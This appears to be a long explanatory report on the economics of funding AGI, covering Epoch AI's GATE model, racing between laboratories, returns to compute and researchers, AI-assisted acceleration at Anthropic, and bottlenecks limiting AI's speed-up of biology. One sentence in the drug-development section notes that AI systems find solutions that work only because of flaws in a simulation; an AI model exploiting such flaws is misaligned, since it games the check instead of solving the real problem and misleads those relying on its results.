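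The planner also needs compute to run the systems after training them. For each task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" by dividing the available compute by the amount needed to do one person's work. Training and running can partly replace each other. Using 10 to 100 times more compute to run a system can make up for about ten times less training, but only within limits, so a small system cannot learn the hardest tasks by running for longer.

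Finally, people and digital workers do the tasks, which combine with ordinary capital and fixed resources such as land to produce output. The tasks are complements, like washing hair and cutting it, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. The formula for the total labour input is:

labour input = (average of *x*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here *x* is the amount of each task that people and machines do. The parameter ρ is negative, with a default value of −0.65. The further it is below zero, the more a scarce task holds back the rest.

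Suppose AI can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks, and people do as much of the other half as before. Because ρ is negative, the unlimited tasks add nothing to the average, which falls to ½. The labour input rises to (½)^(−1/0.65), or about 2.9 times its old level. If the people whose tasks AI took over all move to the remaining half, the labour input doubles to about 5.8 times its old level.

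Output can therefore grow quickly well before AI can do every task. In Potlogea and Ho's default run, growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, though growth above 30% required automating about 50–70% of tasks. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

### Why would anyone spend $25 trillion?

Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho argue that AI would capture much of that value after full automation, so an enormous investment could be worthwhile if it brought full automation sooner.

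As a rough calculation, if full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, spending an extra $25 trillion pays for itself if it brings automation forward by six months. Spending that much every year for four years would have to bring it forward by two years. This simplifies GATE, whose planner gives less weight to consumption in the distant future and counts extra output, not wages. If using an AI system for a job cost exactly what the worker had earned, the money would go to someone else but the world would be no richer. The gain comes from having many more digital workers than there were people to do the job.

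Real investors are less certain than this planner and cannot keep all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings for both problems. One makes the planner underestimate the return on AI research, as a company might if competitors could copy its discoveries. Potlogea and Ho cut the perceived effect of research spending by 90%, and investment in 2025 barely changed. This setting applies only to research, not to buying chips.

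The other setting makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho assumed a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it eventually reaches all of them. With both settings on, the planner invests around 15% of world output in 2025 instead of 24%, mostly because of the uncertainty. That is still about $16 trillion, roughly 40 times what the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's paper spent that year.

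The 15% figure takes into account the planner's fear that AI will stall and the money will be wasted. But full automation is always possible in the simulated world the planner is learning about, so GATE doesn't simulate what would happen to growth if AI did stall.

Potlogea and Ho do not know why actual investment is so much lower. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work. They may also be avoiding unfamiliar risks or copying one another. The model may also be wrong in ways investors can see. Even so, Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

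In its announcement, Epoch AI called the $20 trillion result unrealistic and pointed out that GATE lets AI replace all human labour without the robots that many tasks would need. Its guide to the model says that the results are not its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Those patterns support the idea that large potential gains can justify a large investment, but they don't support a budget of any particular size.

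### What GATE leaves out

GATE leaves out nearly all of science. In the model, chips and AI software improve, but the general level of technology stays constant. AI systems add to the workforce but do not discover drugs or materials or find better ways to run a factory. *GATE* explains that letting AI improve general technology can make growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation cannot easily handle.

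The $25 trillion does not depend on any of the scientific breakthroughs that Hassabis and Karnofsky expect from AI, so including them could make the best investment even larger. But the planner also cannot put money into cancer research or fusion. In GATE, AI is a better use of money than some of today's consumption and ordinary capital, but the model does not compare AI with other research.

The model also leaves out harm from AI. The planner cares only about consumption, so it has no accidents or attacks to avoid and no reason to pay for safety research. Potlogea and Ho say people should weigh the apparent case for more investment against the harm that AI development may do to others.

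Other omissions could change the result in either direction. A shortage of training data might slow automation, and laws might keep people in certain jobs. But some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model was too conservative, because AI systems might improve their own software rapidly without many more chips.

Benzell and Fradkin object most strongly to the default forecast that world output will grow by 23% in 2027. Both put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho agree that the forecast is extremely unlikely. Benzell was also troubled that the most pessimistic settings the website allowed still produced 10% growth in 2030. Funders can't use a model that excludes slow growth to estimate the probability of a boom.

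Benzell and Fradkin also doubted several of the inputs. When Fradkin reduced the range of compute over which automation spreads from 55% to 40% on the website's scale, the boom moved from 2027 to 2028, and he said nobody knows the right value. Benzell objected that the model uses a single number for how well any task can substitute for any other, even hedge trimming for bus driving. He also said he had no idea where the starting figure of 10% of tasks came from. The technical paper explains that Epoch AI chose it so that spending on compute in the model matches spending in the real economy.

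Benzell's main complaint is about saving, which strongly affects the size of the budget. In GATE, a single household with perfect foresight decides how much the world saves. Actual saving also depends on government deficits and on who receives income. Full automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Benzell would let users choose the savings rate, which would turn the $25 trillion from a result of the model into an assumption.

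Fradkin still thought the model was useful because it lets AI researchers and economists see each other's assumptions. Neither economist considered it a good tool for prediction.

### When rivals compete for one prize

Several companies are each paying for their own attempt at AGI, a duplication that a single planner would avoid. Much of the reward may go to whoever succeeds first. Economists compare this to an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins the prize.

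Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and the one that spends more wins. If one always spent $40 billion, the other could win with $41 billion, so neither can settle on a fixed sum. In the stable outcome, each chooses a sum at random between zero and $100 billion. A company that spends $30 billion then has a 30% chance of winning, so its expected prize is also $30 billion. The same is true of any other sum in that range, so neither company expects a profit.

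Each company spends $50 billion on average, so together they spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth. Half the time, they spend more. If one company could have done the work alone for $30 billion, the race costs an extra $70 billion on average. The winner's prize may also include customers taken from the loser, which would make it larger than the benefit to society.

A real AI race should waste less than this, because rivals try different methods and a company that loses can still use its data centres to serve customers. Even so, Benzell divided GATE's training compute by five, the number of leading laboratories, to account for duplication. In the example where each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of tasks, dividing compute by five would reduce automation by about 10 percentage points. Benzell conceded that, with compute growing so fast, this might delay progress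 by only a year.

Fradkin expected underinvestment to be the bigger problem. Companies that develop a technology with many uses keep only part of its benefits, so they tend to spend less on it than would be best for society. He pointed out that only some spending on compute goes to training, and that serving customers need not involve duplication. Neither he nor Benzell had measured the two effects.

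Companies may spend too much on competing versions of similar systems and too little on research that everyone could use. If so, a government could do more good by paying for shared research than by giving one company more money to compete.

### What does actual spending imply?

Wachter and Wachter instead start with what companies are spending and ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify it.

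They treat 2022 as a normal year, when the five companies' capital expenditure of $155 billion only replaced what had worn out. If a quarter of the companies' AI capital wears out each year, the companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. Their actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2.45 trillion. Some of that replaces old equipment, but the rest makes sense only if the companies want to own much more AI capital than before.

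In the model, the amount of capital that companies want rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of *m*, they replace a year's wear on the old stock, expand it to *m* times its size, and then replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

total spending ÷ old stock = 0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*

Solving for *m* gives (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75, or about 2.7, so the companies are investing as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive. That increase alone would add about 5% to US output by 2030, far more than the 0.7 percentage points or so that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates AI will add to productivity over ten years.

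Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so the probabilities below are assumptions.

| Further jumps | Chance | Added to US output by 2030 | Annual AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

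*Wachter and Wachter's three scenarios. Investment is the amount needed to replace equipment as it wears out.*

Without another jump, annual investment would settle well below the companies' plans for 2026. Trillion-dollar budgets would last only if large advances in AI continued. Even with two more jumps, annual investment would be about an eighth of GATE's $25 trillion, though GATE covers the whole world.

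The calculation shows what managers seem to believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, when companies built far more than customers turned out to need. They acknowledge that a race could inflate spending, because the market shares that companies expect may add up to more than the whole market. To test this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity still ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But if several companies fail, the economy will have less working AI capital and a smaller gain in output. Spending might also be too low, because managers may be cautious or companies may limit investment to protect a monopoly.

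Investors could justify all of this spending without expecting AGI, because better coding tools and office software might make the AI sector 2.7 times as productive without doing any science. Amodei expects much more than that, with millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner working many times faster than people. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as the equivalent of 300 million extra workers, producing $52 trillion a year. The AI sector would need about three more such increases in productivity to reach that level, after the one that today's investment implies.

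## Would more money bring AGI sooner?

More money can bring AGI sooner only if AI developers can use it to buy more of what they need. Their main inputs are chips and the power to run them, researchers, experiments, and data.

Developers use chips to train the systems that customers see, to test ideas, and to run AI assistants for their own researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to experiments. An extra dollar spent on research compute therefore mostly pays for experiments.

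Researchers look for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. By one estimate, the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. Developers have also increased their training compute four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although figures since 2024 are scarce. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 each year.

Developers first trained language models mainly on existing text. They now also pay for material such as specialists' worked answers, and build practice tasks that a computer can mark.

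### The case that money works

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of its training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and multiplying it by ten adds about 15.

Whether these are diminishing returns depends on the measure. Every further 15 points takes ten times as much compute, so each point takes more compute than the last. But the futurist Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points correspond to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time. By that measure, doubling the compute produces a system that can handle tasks nearly twice as long.

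The task lengths come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems and measures a task by how long it would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, at a 50% success rate, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do 30-second tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do 12-hour tasks. The true value for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

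Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Developers could expand so quickly because much of what they needed already existed, which was a one-time advantage. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text were also already in digital form.

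Compute, staff and algorithms grew together, so we can't tell from this history how much each contributed to progress. Compute alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the improvement in early 2026 to added tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to larger models. He concludes that the trend doesn't prove that spending another trillion dollars would keep it going.

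### Why each extra dollar adds less

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a standard economic model of innovation. Applied to AI, it gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as:

growth rate = *L*^λ / *A*^β

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *A* is how efficient the algorithms already are. If λ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above zero, improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

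Suppose, for illustration, that both are 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then makes progress only 41% faster. Once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same researchers improve them at half the original rate, so developers have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. The leading laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year.

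Experienced researchers are scarce, and training new ones takes years. If several companies compete for the same people, extra money raises salaries before it increases the number of researchers. Good management is also hard to buy. Second Thoughts counts five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed to develop a leading model, and judges that the spending is not bringing three of them success. It attributes Meta's difficulties to dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.

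New researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If research needs people and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, doubling one without the other adds little. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

When many buyers want the same equipment at once, prices rise. Microsoft's extra $25 billion for memory chips is almost three times the NSF's annual budget. Higher prices should eventually encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but each takes around two years.

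Data centres also need a power supply and a site, and developers cannot always get these quickly by paying more. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the possible limits on further growth. They cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, about an eighth of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026. Opposition has therefore had much less effect on the overall build-out than on particular projects.

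### Is AI starting to speed up its own development?

Diminishing returns would matter less if AI systems could do more of the research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

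METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's use of AI, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and remain in charge of the work.

The public can't check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

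METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

AI progress could double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that more productive research can speed up progress without each improvement leading to a still faster one. Self-reinforcing progress can also end if research becomes harder.

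Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding staff and compute. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI response to better algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They assume that better algorithms raise the ECI as much as extra compute does, which gives 6.5 for the last term. For progress to accelerate by itself, each ECI point must then increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

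To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%.

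The feedback would therefore have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, according to the paper. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains applied over the same 16 points, the feedback would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times as strong.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be 5–10 times as strong, relying on OpenAI's records of real research work. OpenAI's systems succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The results for July 2026 were similar to the average since January, so he saw no continuing acceleration in these results.

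In November, using newer data, Naam estimated that AI at OpenAI completes 80% of research tasks that take people about 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was nine minutes. He accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks much of this was catching up with rivals. His figures are better evidence about everyday research than tests with clear-cut answers. But they could understate progress if researchers give better systems harder tasks that take people just as long.

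None of these estimates rules out stronger feedback soon. Cunningham and colleagues expect each ECI point to become more valuable to research as systems improve. They point out that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. METR's report, published after their paper, makes a near-term acceleration more plausible, but it does not measure whether Anthropic has crossed the paper's threshold.

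Even if AI assistants did cause most of Anthropic's acceleration, money still mattered, because the company pays for the compute that runs them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress, and that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

### Could the money fund the wrong approach?

These estimates assume that improving today's systems will eventually produce AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world well enough. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, complained in 2024 that language models were drawing money and attention away from other approaches.

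Language models once did badly on the ARC puzzles, but the best systems of 2026 do well even on much of the newest version, so the earlier low scores are no longer good evidence against the approach. LeCun's objection is harder to settle, because a system can do excellent mathematics without understanding the physical world well enough to run a laboratory.

In the 2025 survey, 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI, but they were not asked whether more money would help. Some of that money could pay for new approaches. If Marcus is right that added tools are important, the doubters could have been right about scaling alone but underestimated what developers would achieve by combining methods.

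In *Laughable Madness*, the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson objects more broadly to the American proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. He argues that the original project rested on well-tested physics, whereas AI has no adequate theory of intelligence. He compares a project on that scale to paying medieval alchemists to make gold. They had tools and techniques but no theory of matter, so they could not know that their methods would never work.

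Thórisson's 2024 prediction that heavy spending would bring only disappointing progress looks wrong, at least in coding and mathematics. In 2026, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Thórisson's example of AI's limits, GPT-4's inability to play noughts and crosses, is also out of date.

Engineers can also make progress before scientists have a full theory, as they did with steam engines before thermodynamics. But his objection weakens any precise claim about what an AGI budget would buy. The physicists of the Manhattan Project could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed. AGI developers have no comparable calculation for compute or research, so they estimate their needs by extending past trends.

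*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI as a goal as well as to particular ways of reaching it. People who use the term appear to agree on an aim but often mean different things. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A funder who wants AGI for cancer research could help pay for a system that meets this definition but is poor at biology.

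They also warn that fashion and commercial incentives can decide which goals researchers pursue. For decades, the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which followed handwritten rules. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals using several methods.

The history of deep learning supports funding a variety of approaches, but it isn't evidence that language models will fail. The experts who dismissed neural networks were wrong, and today's critics could be wrong too. Supporters of AGI can answer the objection about vague goals by saying which scientific tasks they want a system to do and how they would test it, which would bring them closer to the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

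### What could public money add?

The time that extra money saves depends on how fast the industry is already growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity grows by 1.2% in less than four days.

The NSF's whole budget would add 1.2% to the four companies' spending. If it eventually raised computing capacity by the same percentage, developers would gain less than four days, compared with the 22 days estimated earlier for constant spending. If only $100 billion a year is bringing AGI closer, the NSF's money would add 8.75% to that and save about 26 days.

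If the boom slowed and capacity grew by 20% a year, an extra 1.2% would save more time, about 24 days. The gain would be smaller if the money mainly raised the price of chips, or if developers used it in place of money they would have raised from investors. Developers' own revenue is also growing quickly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

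Public money might therefore do more in lines of research that companies neglect. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that the industry has narrowed its search for general intelligence to coding and AI research. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and cites the human brain as proof that one exists. If so, discovering it could lead to a kind of AI that needs far less compute. The essay also predicts that such AI will appear suddenly and warns of the consequences, so finding it sooner might not be desirable.

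A neglected approach does not need a high chance of success to beat a small addition to compute. Suppose there is a 30% chance that current methods stall, and that in this case a successful alternative would bring AGI ten years sooner. If the chance of finding it is 1 in 400, the expected gain is:

0.30 × 1/400 × 10 years = about 2.7 days

Spending the same money on compute saves just under four days in the 70% of cases where current methods work, for an expected gain of about 2.6 days. That makes the two uses roughly equal, but these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows whether $8.75 billion a year would buy even a 1-in-400 chance. The chance would have to be at least 9% to gain the 99 days needed to offset slowing a science to 75% of its pace.

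Neglected research can also take a long time to produce results. Artificial neural networks took 70 years to go from an early idea to useful products, according to Thórisson. An alternative that needs another 30 years will not bring AGI sooner if current methods produce it in ten.

Public funding could also reduce the duplicated work among rival companies if researchers publish what they find. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sharing improvements between organisations can make progress self-reinforcing across the field even when no organisation could achieve this alone. Publication would make public research do more to speed up AGI, including for developers that take few precautions.

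A government could also pay for research into what extra money achieves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Companies would have to cooperate, but either study would cost far less than an AGI program.

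A funder could also support several projects as small as the one Goertzel proposed and stop those that make no progress, without closing whole programs in chemistry or physics.

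## How much would AGI speed up the other sciences?

Getting AGI sooner helps cancer research only to the extent that AGI then speeds it up. The best-known estimates put the speed-up at ten times or more, while some critics think AI could slow science down. Much of the disagreement is about how much of science is thinking, which a machine could do faster, rather than growing cells, following patients and convincing colleagues.

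### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in a decade

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins when what he calls powerful AI arrives, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that can plan experiments and direct laboratory robots or people in addition to analysing data.

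Amodei reasons in terms of marginal returns. Extra intelligence is worth less when something else is scarce, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on his essay, lists his five limits: experiments take time, some questions need new data, some systems are very complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws are fixed. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for example by developing tests on cells to replace slower tests on animals.

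He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and they often come later than they could have. For instance, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

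Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and build some equipment before they know what to try next. He is less worried about clinical trials, which are slow largely because most new drugs have such small benefits that doctors need many patients to detect them. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

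The estimate depends heavily on his claim that the rest of biology mostly follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of all progress and the other half keeps its old pace, making them ten times as often speeds up biology only 5.5 times, and a decade brings 55 years of progress rather than 100. The CRISPR example also benefits from hindsight. A researcher in 1990 had many odd features of bacteria to investigate, and nobody knows how many dead ends a cleverer one would have tried first. The vaccine trials could finish quickly because the virus was infecting so many people. A drug meant to prevent dementia would need years of follow-up even if it worked perfectly.

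Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's essay underestimated how much AI would speed up science. One saw no reason for AI to stop improving soon after it overtook the cleverest people. Another expected AI to run experiments at least ten times as fast with humanlike robots as it could by working through people. Amodei had written in a footnote that AI would probably keep improving but that other limits would reduce the effect. A third reader asked how he could be sure that nobody would find a way around those limits, given more intellectual work than civilisation has ever devoted to any subject. That is a good reason to be unsure about the limits, but it doesn't show that AI will overcome any particular one.

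### The arithmetic of a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse calculated what it would take for technology as a whole to advance by a century in ten years. They used the same kind of equation that Cunningham and colleagues apply to algorithms:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ / *A*^β

Here *S* is the amount of research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse set β at 2.4 and λ at 0.75. With that λ, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress only about 30 times faster.

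Research effort has grown by about 4% a year since 1930. At that rate, technology settles into steady growth of:

0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

A century in a decade requires ten times that pace, or 12.5% a year. To reach it, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers are using up the easier ideas ten times as fast. Over ten years, the total increase is:

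21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ = about 620 times

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. Their conservative scenario begins when AI systems do as much research thinking as all human researchers together. Each year after that, developers double the compute for running AI and make the software 2.5 times as efficient, while training compute stays flat. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, this growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

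This version of the model treats thinking as the only input to research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the need for laboratories, physical work and slow experiments would hold progress back. In a footnote, they try an equation in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do while they wait for results. Ten million times as much effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is too close to ten to make the case clear, especially since the equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

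They reply that AI could learn more from existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the rest. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance far enough to give technology as a whole a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This may be reassuring about the world economy, but a cancer funder deciding whether to give up grants needs to know how much AGI would speed up cancer research.

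### When part of the work can't go faster

A project often has steps that AGI could not shorten. Let *b* be the share of the project's time that those steps take, and suppose that AGI does everything else *a* times as fast. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*a*)

As *a* grows, the second part of the sum shrinks towards zero but *b* stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/*b*. If a quarter of the time is fixed, the project can go at most four times as fast.

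Suppose that a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years of laboratory research followed by eight years of trials and official review. If AGI does the laboratory research ten times as fast, it takes less than five months instead of four years. The whole program still takes 8.4 years, so patients get the drug only 1.4 times as fast. Even if AGI found the drug instantly, the speed-up would be 12/8, or 1.5. Shortening the trials makes far more difference:

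| Laboratory research | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | none |
| 0.4 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 1.4 |
| No time at all | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| 0.4 years | 4 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 |
| 0.4 years | 1 year | 1.4 years | 8.6 |

*An invented drug program. The last row uses Amodei's estimate of about a year for a very effective drug.*

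The formula limits how soon one drug can arrive, but not how many drugs can go through trials at once. If AGI found ten times as many good candidates, companies could in principle test them all at the same time. Patients would eventually get ten times as many new drugs a year, though each would still take about eight years to develop. Amodei relies partly on this when he says that many discoveries can proceed in parallel.

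More trials would need more money and more patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. At that rate, 500 new drugs a year would cost $1.3 trillion, more than a third of what the world spends on all R&D. The cost per drug would fall if AGI chose candidates that were less likely to fail. Volunteers could be harder to find. Some trials already stop early because they can't recruit enough people, and treatments designed for small groups of patients would leave fewer suitable volunteers for each trial. Tomašev and colleagues, who give this warning, work at Google DeepMind and don't doubt that AI can do science.

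They also explain why AI couldn't skip the experiments. Medical records show which treatments and outcomes occur together, but often can't establish that one caused the other. Simulations help researchers discard bad ideas, but they are approximations, and AI systems are good at finding solutions that work only because of a flaw in the simulation.

Bottlenecks can also disappear. Sequencing a human genome was once slow and expensive, but its cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude and it is now routine. By contrast, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computers and faster laboratory screening.

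### The economics of weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a general version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treat production and research as sets of tasks that depend on one another. When machines do some tasks very cheaply, the essential tasks that are still hard to improve limit growth. GATE makes the same assumption about ordinary production.

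*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research performance as an average across all tasks, with more weight on the tasks done worst. Its main examples use the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

Rich countries spend about two-thirds of their R&D money on people and the rest on equipment, buildings and materials. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, while people kept their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. People's tasks account for two-thirds of the drag on progress, so removing the other third makes research 1.5 times as fast. Laboratories can then spend all their money on people instead of two-thirds of it, which gives another factor of 1.5.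 If AI can do only half of the non-human tasks, because the other half need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the overall speedup falls to 1.44 times.

Automating the tasks that people do now makes a much bigger difference. Even if machines were infinitely good at all their tasks, progress could go at most four times as fast if AI took over a quarter of people's current tasks, and at most 225 times as fast if it took over 90%. A tenfold speed-up, roughly what Amodei predicts for biology, would require AI to take over at least half.

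These limits are higher than 1/*b* because Jones assumes the laboratory can move money to whichever step is slowing it down. This works if the remaining step is, for example, examining tissue samples, since the laboratory can hire more people. Extra money would not shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years, so the limit for that kind of step is still 1/*b*.

Jones supports his choice of average with an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It found bottlenecks in all of them and, in the typical field, results close to the harmonic mean. But the study compared members of research teams, so it isn't direct evidence about machines. Jones also notes that in economics, his own field, a computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as fast.

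If a formula multiplies the productivities of research stages, making one stage ten times as productive makes the whole ten times as productive, however weak the other stages are. *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production* describes a framework that multiplies four stages this way, yet concludes that the weakest stage limits the whole. A harmonic mean, which the weakest stage does limit, better fits a drug program in which faster laboratory work leaves the trials as slow as before.

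### What would happen to a three-year project?

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements of how much AI has sped up particular tasks. They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and counted only the experiments as physical work. They found 20 estimates in 16 publications. Most of the estimated speedups were either less than threefold or very high, so they used two scenarios. In the first, which represents current AI, all tasks go twice as fast. In the second, very advanced AI does the cognitive tasks 100 times as fast and the physical work 25 times as fast.

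They then applied these figures to an invented 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of physical work that AI can speed up, and three months of biological processes that it can't. Current AI would cut the project to 19.5 months. Advanced AI would cut it to 3.6 months, of which three would be the unavoidable biology:

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

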